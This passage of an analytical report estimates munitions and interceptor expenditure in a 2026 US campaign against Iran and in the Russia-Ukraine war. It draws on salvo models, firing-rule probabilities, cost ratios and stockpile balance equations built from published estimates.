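The often-quoted pace of 300 to 500 targets a day fits most of March. The last two rows are much less reliable because Central Command rounded its totals down. General Caine still cited "more than 11,000 targets" on 31 March, a day before the command announced 12,300. If the true total on 28 March was 11,800, the average for the next four days was about 125 a day rather than 325. The pace probably slowed towards the ceasefire, but these totals are too imprecise to show when.

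The "12,000" in some reports is therefore the 1 April total, and the "13,000" is the total just before the ceasefire. In May, Cooper's *Statement for the Record* (2026) to a Senate committee referred to "over 13,500 strikes" in 38 days. At the hearing, he mentioned 13,629 munitions when answering a question about civilian casualties, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. The two numbers are so close that he was evidently counting weapons both times.

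Dividing 13,629 weapons by about 13,000 targets gives 1.05 weapons per target, well below the two or three that the formula usually produces. Cooper's figures for the first 100 hours, more than 2,000 munitions for nearly 2,000 targets, give almost the same ratio. One likely reason is that Central Command counts each aim point as a target, so an air base with six hangars counts as six targets. Crews who control the sky can also drop one bomb, check the result, and return if it failed. Multiplying the official number of targets by two or three will greatly overestimate the number of weapons used.

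### From missiles to bombs

On 4 March, Bloomberg Government's *US Use of Costly Weapons Against Iran Tests Limits of Inventory* (2026) pointed out that the United States was using up missiles meant for more formidable enemies despite having a massive stock of precision bombs. The reason was Iran's surviving air-defence missiles. A JDAM bomb's range is about 25 km, so aircraft carrying it would have had to fly within their reach.

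US forces struck more than 1,500 air defence targets and destroyed about 80 per cent of Iran's air defence systems, Caine said in a Department of War account. Those targets were roughly one in nine of all the targets in the campaign. An attacker has to make this effort once, near the start, and its size depends much more on the enemy's defences than on the length of the war. A two-week campaign against Iran would have needed nearly as many strikes on air defences as the 39-day one.

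Analysts disagree about how long the expensive opening phase lasted. POGO assumed that US forces began to control the air after 24 hours. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* describes about five days of heavy use of expensive missiles, followed by a phase of mostly short-range bombs. On 31 March, a month into the war, Caine said that growing control of the air had allowed the first B-52 flights over Iranian territory, according to Lopez's *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury* (2026). These accounts are consistent if US forces gained control gradually. Stealthy aircraft could enter defended areas early, while the B-52, a large 1950s bomber that is easy to detect by radar, had to wait. Until then, it could still launch JASSMs from a distance.

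The fall in the war's daily cost is indirect evidence of the switch to bombs. Pentagon officials reportedly told Congress that the first six days cost $11.3 billion, and CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* put the total at $16.5 billion by the twelfth day. The average daily cost therefore fell from about $1.9 billion to less than $0.9 billion, while the number of targets struck per day did not fall. Part of the saving came from using fewer interceptors, because Iran was launching far fewer missiles by then, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the switch.

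The need for speed also favoured bombs over long-range missiles. According to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026), Caine said US forces found and struck 4,000 targets in real time. A missile launcher that has just come out of a tunnel may be gone before a Tomahawk arrives, but an aircraft already overhead can bomb it within minutes. AI targeting software may have helped staffs find such targets quickly, but its contribution cannot be measured from the totals.

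The switch to bombs was never complete. If the newspaper totals for the first month and for the whole campaign are about right, crews fired some 250 Tomahawks and JASSMs in the last nine days, or about 28 a day, compared with about 62 a day in the first month. CSIS believes the remaining targets were too distant or too well defended for bombs. During the ceasefire, US forces fired 49 Tomahawks on a single day, 10 June, about seven months of purchases at the past decade's average rate. Iran's air defences were badly damaged by then, so they are unlikely to fully explain the use of Tomahawks. A Tomahawk strike also puts no pilot at risk and needs no permission from a host government, and both may matter more to a president during a ceasefire than the size of the stock.

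### One target in six, or one in four

US forces fired about 2,200 Tomahawks, JASSMs and PrSMs before the ceasefire, enough for 17 per cent of the 13,000 targets, or about one in six. The true share cannot be higher, because each missile can destroy only one target, and some targets took more than one missile.

The share of targets struck with long-range missiles cannot be much lower either. US forces used only about 600 more weapons than the number of targets they struck. Even if all of those extra weapons were long-range missiles, the other 1,600 missiles would still have been used on separate targets, about one in eight of the total.

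This sum leaves out the Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS), the older ground-launched missile that PrSM is replacing. ATACMS has a range of about 300 km, enough to reach Iran from across the Gulf, but it is scarce because production ended in 2007. The Washington Post reported in August that the army had fired more than 1,300 of its tactical ballistic missiles in the first weeks of the war, in an article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump, Hegseth clashed at Camp David over Iran missile depletion concerns* (2026). The New York Times had earlier reported a total of more than 1,000 for ATACMS and PrSM together, according to Business Today (2026).

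Adding 1,000 to 1,300 of these missiles raises the total to between 3,100 and 3,400, or about one target in four. Since ATACMS is a long-range missile, one in four is the better ceiling for the campaign. One in six applies only to the three types the United States still buys.

The ATACMS figures are less certain than those for the Tomahawk. CSIS estimated in March that the army had about 1,000 ATACMS in all, and in April that as many as 800 might be left. The Payne Institute estimated in Small Wars Journal (2026) that 320 ATACMS and PrSMs were fired in the first 16 days, nearly half of the combined stock. An official's figure of 1,300 fired is therefore higher than the number outside analysts thought the army owned. Either their estimates of the stock were too low, or the official's count includes other rockets from the same launchers. Later leaks support heavy use. Two sources told Reuters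 in August that the army had used "virtually all" of both types, according to FBC News' *US has used 'virtually all' of its long-range precision missiles* (2026).

On any of these counts, US forces struck about three-quarters or more of their targets with weapons other than long-range missiles. The campaign could not have kept up its pace otherwise. By CSIS's estimates, the prewar stock of Tomahawks, JASSMs and PrSMs was about 7,600. At 330 targets a day, that stock would have lasted 23 days with one missile per target and less than 12 with two. These figures assume that the entire worldwide stock was within reach of Iran.

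### Ships that cannot reload at sea

Once a ship has fired its Tomahawks, it must reload before it can use any held in depots. Destroyers and cruisers carry their missiles in vertical tubes set into the deck, and crews normally reload them in port, where a crane lowers each heavy canister into its tube. In October 2024 the US Navy tested a device for reloading at sea on the cruiser *Chosin*, using an empty canister, but warships did not have it for the war with Iran.

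The number of ships in range therefore sets a limit well below the national stock. CSIS judged that the 1,000 or more Tomahawks fired before the ceasefire could be nearly all those available in the region, assuming that two guided-missile submarines were there. Two such submarines can carry up to 308 between them. The remaining 700 or so would take 12 surface ships carrying 61 each, the top of CSIS's range, or about 23 carrying 30 each. The navy keeps actual loads secret.

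Having to reload in port also limits the daily average, even when the first salvo is large. Twelve ships with 40 Tomahawks each can fire all 480 in one night. If each ship then spends ten days on station and needs two weeks to sail to port, reload and return, the group averages 480 missiles every 24 days, or 20 a day. A closer port or more ships would raise that average, but more missiles in the depot would not.

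A destroyer carries its Tomahawks and interceptors in the same launch tubes, so when it leaves to reload, it takes its interceptors with it. Commanders may therefore keep a ship in place after it has fired its last Tomahawk. They also have to choose the mix before the ship sails, and a tube loaded with a Tomahawk cannot hold an interceptor.

Bombers avoid this limit because they reload each time they land. CSIS notes that B-52s continued to fly from British bases with JASSMs. Bombers depend instead on a host government's consent and on a stock of missiles at the right airfield.

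### The risk to aircrews

CSIS notes that using cheap bombs saves missiles but puts aircraft and their crews at greater risk, because they must fly over enemy territory to drop the bombs.

American aircraft losses over Iran were low. The Congressional Research Service identified 42 American aircraft lost or damaged, and most of those lost were drones. Cooper counted more than 10,200 sorties, or individual flights, before the ceasefire, which works out to about four aircraft lost or damaged per thousand sorties. That rate overstates the danger to crews because it includes drones. American commanders accept the loss of drones far more readily than the loss of crewed aircraft, so a low number of pilot deaths partly reflects a decision about which aircraft to send.

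A higher loss rate would change the calculation. Suppose 200 aircraft each fly once a day for 30 days. If the enemy shoots down one in 200 each day, 172 are left at the end. If it shoots down one in 20, only 43 are left, and most commanders would stop the flights long before that. They would then have to go back to long-range missiles and use them at the campaign's opening rate for as long as the defences held.

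Iran was a favourable case for the switch. Israel had already damaged its air defences in October 2024 and again in June 2025, and Iran's air force could do little to stop attacking aircraft. China has many more launchers, modern fighters and warships with their own air defence missiles. The low share of scarce missiles used against Iran is therefore weak evidence about a war in which bombers may never get within 25 km of their targets.

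India's air force moved in the opposite direction during the May 2025 fighting with Pakistan. India struck nine sites on the first night, 7 May, and lost an undisclosed number of fighters. General Anil Chauhan, its chief of defence staff, later said that the air force corrected its tactics and flew again two days later, striking from long range. On 10 May it hit Pakistani air bases, partly with BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile developed with Russia. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

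That war was too short to test either country's stocks. Air Marshal Narmdeshwar Tiwari, the vice-chief of the Indian air force, said that fewer than 50 weapons had been enough to bring Pakistan to talks. That count probably leaves out drones, but it is still far fewer than the more than 2,000 munitions US forces used over Iran in a similar number of hours. At about 12 missiles a day, even a small stock lasts for weeks, so the lack of a shortage in May 2025 does not show that India or Pakistan had enough for a longer war. The United States fired about as many Tomahawks on 10 June 2026, during a ceasefire.

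## Working out how fast missile defence uses interceptors

An attacker who runs short of Tomahawks can switch to bombs once the enemy's air defences are gone, but a defender against ballistic missiles has no cheaper alternative. Crews must keep firing Patriot, THAAD or Standard Missile interceptors for as long as the enemy keeps launching. This is the main reason the war with Iran has used about two-thirds of the American Patriots but only about a third of the Tomahawks.

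Expenditure on the defending side is again the product of three numbers:

interceptors fired = incoming missiles × share that crews engage × interceptors per missile

How fast missile defence uses interceptors depends on how many missiles the enemy fires, what share of them the defender tries to intercept, and how many interceptors it fires at each. The enemy decides how many missiles to fire, although bombing its launchers can reduce the number. Commanders can save interceptors by ignoring missiles that would land harmlessly, or by firing fewer interceptors at each missile and accepting a greater chance that one will get through.

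### The salvo model

The best-known simple model of missile attack and defence comes from Wayne Hughes, a retired naval officer who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School in California. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, applied it to battles between ships. He counted the well-aimed missiles in a salvo, subtracted those that the defenders destroy, and divided the rest by the number of hits that put one ship out of action:

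ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

Here A ships each fire α well-aimed missiles at B ships. Each defending ship destroys b₃ missiles, b₁ hits put one ship out of action, and ΔB is the number of ships lost.

Suppose four ships each fire eight missiles at four others, and each defender can stop eight. The defenders destroy all 32 missiles. If a fifth attacker joins, the salvo grows by a quarter to 40 missiles, and eight get through. If two hits disable a ship, those eight are enough to disable all four defenders.

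The same subtraction applies to a base on land. A THAAD battery with 48 loaded interceptors can engage 24 missiles if its crew fires two at each. If 30 missiles arrive together, the crew has no interceptors left for six of them, but it can engage all 30 if they arrive in three groups of ten with time to reload in between. So the number of loaded interceptors matters as much as the national stockpile during a single raid.

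The number of radars also limits missile defence. The United States has received only 13 of the radars that guide THAAD interceptors, according to CSIS, and a battery cannot use its missiles without one. An Iranian missile may have damaged at least one THAAD battery in the Middle East, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves Missile Defenses to Middle East*, and in March the United States moved some air defence equipment there from South Korea.

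Hughes's model is useful for seeing which numbers matter, but he did not offer it as a way to forecast battles. He cited a thesis by T. R. Beall, who tested simple equations against historical naval battles. The equations reproduced the results well when Beall used the hit rates and the ships that had actually taken part. Hughes concluded that without that information, no model, however complex, could have predicted the outcome. Claims that use his model to state how many missiles a real base would stop deserve distrust.

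### One interceptor or two

Suppose 100 missiles arrive and each interceptor has a kill probability of 0.8. If crews fire two at each missile, they use 200 interceptors. Each missile has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, chance of surviving both, so about four get through. If crews instead fire one at each missile, wait for the result and fire again only at the survivors, which engineers call shoot-look-shoot, they use 100 interceptors and then about 20 more. About four missiles still get through, but the crews use about 80 fewer interceptors.

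| Firing rule | Interceptors used | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at each missile | 100 | 20 | Almost nil |
| Two at each | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| One, look, one more at survivors | 120 | 4 | 2% |
| Three at each | 300 | 0.8 | 45% |
| Two, look, two more at survivors | 208 | 0.2 | 85% |

The last column shows why defenders of cities and barracks fire so many interceptors. Even a defence that stops 96 per cent of missiles will almost certainly let at least one through if a hundred are fired.

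A defence system can also reach a high interception rate with mediocre interceptors if it fires several at each target. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) examined the system that protects American territory against long-range missiles, whose effectiveness officials put in the "high 90s". That figure was based on firing four interceptors at each target. If the rate is 97 per cent and the shots are independent, each interceptor works only about 58 per cent of the time.

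Patriot crews often fire two interceptors at the start because they have no time to see whether the first one hits. A ballistic missile takes about ten minutes to fly from Iran to Israel, but only four or five to cross the Gulf. It covers the last 30 km, about the distance at which Patriot works, in roughly 20 seconds. By the time a crew knows that the first interceptor has missed, it may be too late to fire a second.

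Patriot crews can save interceptors when THAAD or the SM-3 defends the same place. Those systems try to hit a missile much higher up, so a Patriot crew can wait to see whether they succeed before firing. In July, though, CSIS noted that the navy's ships, which carry the SM-3, were generally too far away to help defend the bases under attack. Without the ships, Patriot crews lose one of their chances to save interceptors.

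The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, usually assumes that defenders fire three interceptors at each incoming missile, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. No Longer Has Enough Interceptors to Deter China*. Heritage (2026) estimated that a revised firing rule would cut demand in a war with China by 22 per cent for Patriot interceptors and 44 per cent for THAAD.

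### Failures that happen together

All of these sums assume that one interceptor's miss has nothing to do with the next one's. Often it does. If the radar never picks up a missile, or the software mistakes a warhead for a decoy, every shot at it is wasted or never fired. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, put this into the formula:

chance of destroying a missile = T × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

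where p is the kill probability of one interceptor, n is the number fired and T is the chance that no such shared failure occurs. With T at 0.95 and p at 0.8, two interceptors per missile stop 91 per cent of the missiles. Four stop just under 95 per cent. Against 100 missiles, the extra 200 interceptors prevent about four hits, and no number of interceptors can bring the average below five.

Interceptors can also share an internal fault. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* describes a failed test of the homeland system, reportedly caused by a battery problem apparently shared by every interceptor of the two types then in use. Earlier tests had not revealed the problem because they put less stress on the battery. Firing more interceptors with the same battery would not have helped much.

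Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War shows how far a kill probability can fall short of expectations. Iraq's missiles were badly built, and some swerved and broke up as they came down, leaving debris that acted as decoys. Wilkening put the kill probability of the Patriots of that time at 0.09 to 0.25, and possibly lower, while designers of later systems hoped for 0.80 to 0.85. At 0.25, a crew would need 12 interceptors to have the same chance of destroying a target as two at 0.8. Today's PAC-3 MSE is a very different missile, which destroys its target by colliding with it, but it could also fall short of expectations against threats it hasn't been tested on.

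Shared failures also make averages misleading. A defence that lets through four missiles in every raid of 100 has the same average as one that stops 24 such raids completely and the 25th not at all, but the second is far more dangerous. In *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*, Armstrong added chance to Hughes's equations and found that the average number of surviving ships could be highly misleading about the likely outcomes. He later checked his model against computer simulations of 486 battles. It was generally accurate, but less so when missiles tended to succeed or fail together.

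### The Red Sea and June 2025

The US Navy used interceptors slowly in the Red Sea campaign. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, said in January 2025 that ships had fired about 120 SM-2s (an older, shorter-range relative of the SM-6), 80 SM-6s and 20 other interceptors in 15 months, or about 15 missiles a month. The Houthis mostly sent a few drones or missiles at a time, so ships' crews had time to work out which ones they could stop with guns.

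Iran's attacks on Israel were much larger. According to CSIS, American ships fired between four and seven SM-3s at Iranian ballistic missiles in April 2024, the first use of that interceptor in combat. They fired about 80 in the twelve-day war of June 2025.

THAAD crews fired more than 150 interceptors in the same twelve days. Replacing 150 takes about 19 months at the factory's rate of 96 a year. The actual wait looked longer because the Pentagon's budget books at the time showed a gap in deliveries.

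Some published figures for that war are lower. Air Force Times gave a range of 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors, also from CSIS, and even 100 would be a year's production.

Patriot's largest test in that war came at Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar, when Iran retaliated for the bombing of its nuclear sites. POGO estimates that two batteries fired 28 to 56 PAC-3 MSEs at about 14 ballistic missiles. Those totals are exactly two and four interceptors per missile, so POGO probably assumed a firing rule rather than counting launches. At POGO's price of $4.6 million each, the interceptors cost between $129 million and $258 million.

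### Iran's launches in 2026

Iran's ballistic missile fire in 2026 fell from about 125 a day in the first four days to about 12 a day after a week, according to CSIS. General Caine said missile attacks had fallen by more than 80 per cent within the first week and called this a sign that the strikes were weakening Iran, according to Briefly's *Iran gambles that its drones and missiles can outlast the US*.

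Just over a week into the war, the Israeli military said that it and the Americans had destroyed 75 per cent of Iran's missile launchers. It had an interest in reporting a high number, and launchers are hard to count from the air because crews hide them in tunnels and set out dummies. Even if the claim is right, it does not fully explain the drop in Iranian fire. With a quarter of its launchers left, Iran could have kept up a quarter of its original fire, but it managed only about a tenth. The surviving crews would therefore have been launching less than half as often as before. They may have been hiding from aircraft, cut off from their commanders or saving missiles for a longer war.

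The later fighting partly supports the last explanation, since Iran still had missiles to fire in June and July. On 2 June it launched five at Kuwait and Bahrain. Two fell short or broke up, and American and Bahraini crews intercepted the other three, according to CENTCOM's *U.S., Partner Forces Defend Against Aggressive Iranian Behavior* (2026). Three days later Iran fired seven more. CENTCOM (2026) reported that defenders intercepted six and the seventh missed its target. These are initial accounts from one side, and Iran claimed to have damaged the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain.

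Iran's attacks on American bases in Jordan were larger and better planned. Over five days in June it sent waves of drones and missiles at three of the bases, and some of the missiles could change course in flight, which forced American crews to use more Patriots, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran adapted attacks on US bases in Middle East*. On 17 July a missile hit a housing unit on a base in Jordan and killed three American soldiers. "We shot down almost all the missiles, one leaked through," said Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. One leak does not prove that the defence was failing, because if crews fire two interceptors with a kill probability of 0.8 at each of 25 missiles, the chance that at least one missile gets through is 64 per cent.

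### How many interceptors the Americans fired

*The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) reports that internal Pentagon estimates in April put the number of Patriots fired at more than 1,200. That is near the middle of CSIS's range of 1,060 to 1,430, so it is one of the war's better-supported figures.

Dividing CSIS's range by 39 days gives an average of about 32 Patriots a day. An average cannot show how the rate changed over time, so it does not support Small Wars Journal's claim that firing stayed heavy after the first week. If crews fired in proportion to Iran's launches, they used nearly half of the 1,200 Patriots in the first four days, or about 140 a day, and only about 15 a day after the first week. This estimate is rough because it leaves out cruise missiles and drones and assumes that the defenders kept to the same firing rule.

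Estimates for THAAD show the same early peak. The Payne Institute, writing in Small Wars Journal, estimated that 198 interceptors were used in the first 16 days. CSIS's highest figure for the whole 39 days is 290, which leaves at most 92 for the remaining 23 days.

| Campaign | Interceptor | Number fired | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Sea, to January 2025 | SM-2 and SM-6 | About 200 | Fewer than 1 |
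| June 2025 | THAAD | More than 150 | About 12 |
| June 2025 | SM-3 | About 80 | About 7 |
| 2026, first 16 days | THAAD | 198 | About 12 |
| 2026, first 39 days | Patriot | 1,060–1,430 | 27–37 |
| 2026, first 39 days | SM-3 | 130–250 | 3–6 |
| 2026, 8–27 July | Patriot | About 230 | About 12 |

In the first week of the 2026 war, the analyst Kelly Grieco told Air Force Times that the United States would use half of its interceptors in four to five weeks at the previous year's rate. Her forecast was fairly accurate because the United States fired THAADs at similar rates in 2025 and early 2026. By CSIS's April estimates, it used about half of its Patriots and at least half of its THAADs in the campaign, which lasted five and a half weeks.

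After the ceasefire, Patriot did almost all of the missile defence. ABC News, using CSIS's figures, reported that the THAAD stock stayed level between April and late July while the Patriot stock fell by another tenth of its prewar size. The table's figure of 12 Patriots a day is based on the assumption that crews fired all the missiles in that drop after 8 July. It may be a little low, because new deliveries would have replaced some of the missiles fired.

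At 12 a day, the 800 or so Patriots that CSIS thought were left would last more than two months. At the rate of the war's first four days, they would be gone in less than a week. Whether the United States has "enough" Patriots for a renewed war therefore depends mostly on how many missiles Iran can still launch at once, and outsiders know that number much less well than the size of the American stock.

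The Jerusalem Post reported that a source had given the New York Times a higher figure, fewer than 1,700 Patriots left. If the true number was just under 1,700, and the leak to CNN that month was right that about half the stock was gone, American forces had fired about 1,700 from a stock of about 3,400. CSIS's figures imply that they fired about 1,500 or 1,600. The leaks and CSIS would then roughly agree on use but differ by about a thousand on the starting stock, perhaps because the Pentagon counts more of the older interceptors. But "fewer than 1,700" is only an upper limit, and is also consistent with 800 left.

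### Israeli and Gulf stocks

American forces did much of the work of defending Israel in 2026. A US official told the Washington Post, in a passage reproduced by the website News Anarchist (2026), that they had fired about 120 more interceptors than Israel and engaged twice as many Iranian missiles. If both countries had fired the same number at each missile, the Americans would have fired about 240 interceptors and Israel about 120. But US officials also said that the Americans fired more than 200 THAADs for Israel, and their ships fired Standard Missiles as well, so the American total was probably higher than 240, and American crews probably fired more interceptors at each missile than Israeli crews did.

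Israel does not publish how many interceptors it holds. Unlike the Gulf states, it makes its own, but it would still have to stop more missiles itself if the US intercepted fewer. That happened on one night in June, when the US military intercepted none of the ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel, according to News Times' *US did not intercept Iranian missiles fired at Israel, report says* (2026). The report adds that an Israeli military official had said the US did intercept some. It gives no reason for the US decision, but the Americans may have been saving THAAD interceptors, or the Israelis may have been able to manage without them.

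For the Gulf states, the best public evidence is the notices that the US government publishes when it approves an arms sale. In August 2022, the State Department approved up to 96 THAAD interceptors for the United Arab Emirates and 300 Patriot missiles of an older type for Saudi Arabia. Each notice gives the maximum size of one order, but doesn't show how many missiles the buyer ordered, received or had left by 2026.

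Interceptor use by the Gulf states is just as uncertain. Iran aimed much of its early fire at the Emirates, and CSIS thinks that Gulf crews may have fired Patriots at cheap drones in the first days. American crews rarely did this. Briefly reported that Iran surprised some analysts by spreading its attacks across several countries instead of trying to overwhelm one country's defences. Under the salvo model, that choice probably helped the defenders.

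### Letting some missiles through

By late July, American commanders were letting through some Iranian missiles and drones that were off course or unlikely to hit American forces, according to an NBC News report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *MUNITIONS RUNNING LOW*.

Ignoring harmless missiles is ordinary practice, and Israel's Iron Dome system has done it since 2011, so by itself it is weak evidence of a shortage. But an anonymous official told The Intercept (2026) that stocks were so depleted that American forces were not shooting down every missile and drone aimed at American and allied targets. The official said they let one through only when they judged that no American lives were at risk. On that account, the missiles let through could include accurate ones that would destroy an empty hangar or an ally's property. Neither report gives the number of missiles that crews let through.

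Crews can also ration by firing fewer interceptors at each missile. OPB's *The US says it thwarted an Iranian missile attack* (2026) reported a July warning from CSIS that crews might have to do this, and that it would raise the chance of a missile getting through. If each interceptor has a 0.8 probability of destroying its target, firing one instead of two at each missile in a 100-missile attack saves 100 interceptors but lets 16 more missiles through on average.

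Damage to bases doesn't show how much the Americans rationed interceptors. By July Iranian attacks had damaged the navy's regional headquarters in Bahrain, army bases in Kuwait and sites in five other countries, and the Yeshiva World summary puts the cost of repairs at billions of dollars. Much of this damage may date from the opening barrage, when the Americans still had most of their Patriots. The military had also moved thousands of troops away from its bases months earlier. Commanders can more easily let a missile land on an emptier base, so the evacuation saved interceptors as well as lives.

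### What interceptors cost and what they are worth

POGO estimates that the munitions used in the first weeks of the war were worth $7.58 billion. Four types of interceptor accounted for 76.4 per cent of that value but 10.5 per cent of the rounds fired. POGO concludes that the United States spends $27.45 on defensive munitions for every dollar on offensive ones.

That conclusion does not follow from its own totals. The four interceptor types cost $5.79 billion and everything else cost about $1.79 billion, a ratio of 3.2 to 1. POGO's larger figure compares average prices, with an average interceptor costing about 27 times as much as an average bomb or strike missile. Interceptors accounted for 76.4 per cent of the money and 10.5 per cent of the rounds, a ratio of 7.28. Offensive weapons accounted for 23.6 per cent of the money and 89.5 per cent of the rounds, a ratio of 0.264. Dividing the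 first ratio by the second gives about 27.6, which matches POGO's figure apart from rounding.

The ratio of 3 to 1 holds up fairly well under different counts. POGO assumed far fewer Patriots and Tomahawks than CSIS did. At the prices in Small Wars Journal, CSIS's interceptor estimates come to between $12 billion and $19 billion. The Tomahawks, JASSMs and PrSMs fired before the ceasefire cost about $5.5 billion, and some 11,000 bombs at up to $100,000 each add about $1 billion. On these estimates, defence cost two to three times as much as attack. The upper figure is probably too high because it is based on the price of the most expensive version for every SM-3.

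POGO says that a Patriot costs about 131 times as much as a Shahed-type drone. That ratio is right, but American crews seldom fired Patriots at drones, and cheap interceptor drones may make this rarer still. Patriots do have to stop ballistic missiles, and POGO gives an upper price of $5 million to $8 million for each of Iran's. Firing two Patriots at one missile costs about $8 million, so the exchange is close to even at those prices and worse for the defender if Iran's missiles are cheaper.

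Defenders of missile defence usually answer such ratios by saying that an interceptor is worth the damage it prevents, whatever the incoming missile cost. If a Patriot interceptor costs $4 million and has a kill probability of 0.8, firing one at each incoming missile costs $5 million per missile stopped. Firing a second at each stops only 16 more missiles in 100, at $25 million each, and a third stops about three more, at $125 million each. Two interceptors are plainly worth firing to protect a barracks or a THAAD radar, and a third may be too. For an empty warehouse, even the first is doubtful.

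This reply is convincing for a crew with a full stock, but it leaves out the interceptor's value later in the war. A Patriot fired at a missile heading for a warehouse in July cannot protect a barracks in August, and no sum of money can replace it by then. During a shortage, the damage it could have prevented later may be far more than $4 million. The defender loses that later protection even when the incoming weapon costs almost nothing.

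POGO accepts that crews had to use the interceptors they had. It wants Congress to know the cost ratios when deciding whether to buy more of the same interceptors, cheaper defences or weapons that destroy missiles before launch. For that decision, the overall ratio of roughly three dollars to one is more useful, because it shows where the money went.

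## Judging stocks when both sides keep producing: Russia and Ukraine

Estimates of American stocks start from a prewar total and subtract what crews have fired. That method suits a war of a few months, because factories add little in that time. Russia and Ukraine have been building and firing weapons since February 2022, and by Ukrainian estimates Russia now makes as many Iskander-M ballistic missiles in two months as it has in stock. In a war this long, monthly output matters more than the current stock.

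### The balance equation

A stockpile grows with what factories and foreign suppliers deliver and shrinks with what crews fire:

next month's stock = this month's stock + output + imports − use

Most published figures for Russia come from HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency. In October 2026 HUR estimated that Russia had about 115 Iskander-Ms, truck-launched missiles with a range of 500 km, and was making up to 65 a month, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026). In mid-July HUR had counted just over 100. If Russia made 65 a month for the three months in between, it added 195 missiles and fired about 180, or 60 a month.

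Russia has 115 missiles in stock and builds 65 a month, so after another month of firing 60 it would have 120. Dividing 115 by 60 leaves out production and wrongly predicts that the stock will run out in under two months. Russia could even fire 100 a month for three months, which would take the stock down to 80, then 45, then 10. After that it could fire only what its factories delivered, unless imports arrived. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) reports that HUR thinks North Korea may send up to 160 ballistic missiles of its own types.

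The Ukrainian Air Force has not said how many ballistic missiles Russia launched in autumn 2026. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports an estimate by Frontline Data Lab, a research group, of 248 in 83 days, or about 90 a month, plus 83 hypersonic missiles. If 60 of the 90 were Iskander-Ms, most of the other 30 were probably RM-48Us, old air defence missiles that Russia converts to hit ground targets at a rate of about 40 a month. The two estimates are consistent, though both are Ukrainian and may share some data.

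The same calculation for all missile types does not match the reported fall in stocks. Welsch cites intelligence assessments that Russia's stock of missiles with a range above 350 km fell by 300 to 500 in six months, to at least 1,800. HUR's output figures for Iskander-M, Kh-101, Kalibr, Onyx and Zircon add up to about 185 a month. By Welsch's count, Russia launched an average of 183 missiles a month between January and July, including some of shorter range, so the stock should have stayed about level. Welsch counts attacks on civilian targets, and the missing missiles may have been fired at military ones. The factories also built fewer missiles early in the year, and HUR says they have had to recall whole batches of Kh-101 air-launched cruise missiles because of faults.

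### Why the forecasts of 2022 and 2023 failed

In October 2022 Oleksii Reznikov, then Ukraine's defence minister, published a tally of three families of Russian missile, according to which Russia had 609 left of the 1,844 it held before the invasion. These included 124 of its original 900 Iskanders. Russia had been firing about 100 Iskanders a month, so at that rate the rest would have lasted about five weeks. Britain's Ministry of Defence wrote that month that Russian industry probably could not build advanced munitions as fast as the armed forces were using them. In December Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, made the same judgement, and Ukrainian officials said that Russia had enough missiles for only a few more large attacks. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, told USA Today in March 2023 that Russia would be out of military tools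 if it failed that spring.

Four years after Reznikov's tally, HUR's estimate of the Iskander stock is almost the same, but Russia fires far more ballistic missiles than it did then. Ballistic launches were rare in late 2022, and the inventory often limited what Russia could fire, according to CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025). The forecasters were right about that shortage but wrong to expect it to last.

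The error arose partly because Reznikov's tally left out weapons that Russia was already firing at cities or soon would, such as S-300 air defence missiles and Onyx anti-ship missiles. HUR now estimates that Russia has more than 600 Onyx and up to 400 converted air defence missiles. The prewar totals were also estimates, because Russia keeps the real figures secret. Commanders may hold missiles back, too. HUR says that most new Kalibrs, which ships and submarines launch, now go into reserve, so a month with few Kalibr launches is weak evidence that few are left.

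Sanctions slowed Russian production less than Western governments hoped. Conflict Armament Research, a London group that traces weapons, examined pieces of Kh-101 missiles fired at Kyiv in November 2022 and found that the factory had finished at least one of the missiles after September. Russia still buys foreign electronics through shell companies and countries with lax customs checks, and a Russian military intelligence unit, the 20th Directorate, runs some of the purchasing, according to CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks*. In October 2026, Andrii Yusov of HUR described the same routes as grey imports and smuggling (h.ua, *Росія працює наближено до максимальних виробничих потужностей озброєнь*, 2026). Dependence on imports is still a weakness. Welsch reports that Russia cannot make enough small jet engines for its newer drones and has to import costly ones from China, which slows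 production.

Russia also expanded its plants and moved capacity between them. According to CSIS, the number of ballistic missiles fired at Ukraine rose by more than 700 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Some production lines now exceed their targets, with Kh-101 output at 140 per cent of the monthly target. Iskander-M output rose by about a tenth in 2026, partly because Russia stopped making the Kinzhal missile.

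The largest change came from drones. In late 2022 Russia launched fewer than 300 Shaheds a month and imported most of them from Iran. It then built its own version, the Geran, at Alabuga in Tatarstan, and by 2024 launches consistently exceeded 1,000 a month. HUR now estimates output at about 10,000 drones a month, including decoys. The forecasts covered missiles, not drones. A Geran carries a much smaller warhead than an Iskander, but thousands of them kept the bombardment going while missile production recovered.

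Britain's Ministry of Defence made an assessment in March 2023 that has held up better than others from that period. It suggested that the gaps between large attacks were growing because Russia had to save up newly built missiles before each one. A country in that position has used much of its old stock and relies on monthly output, but it can keep attacking for years.

### Launches and interceptions since 2024

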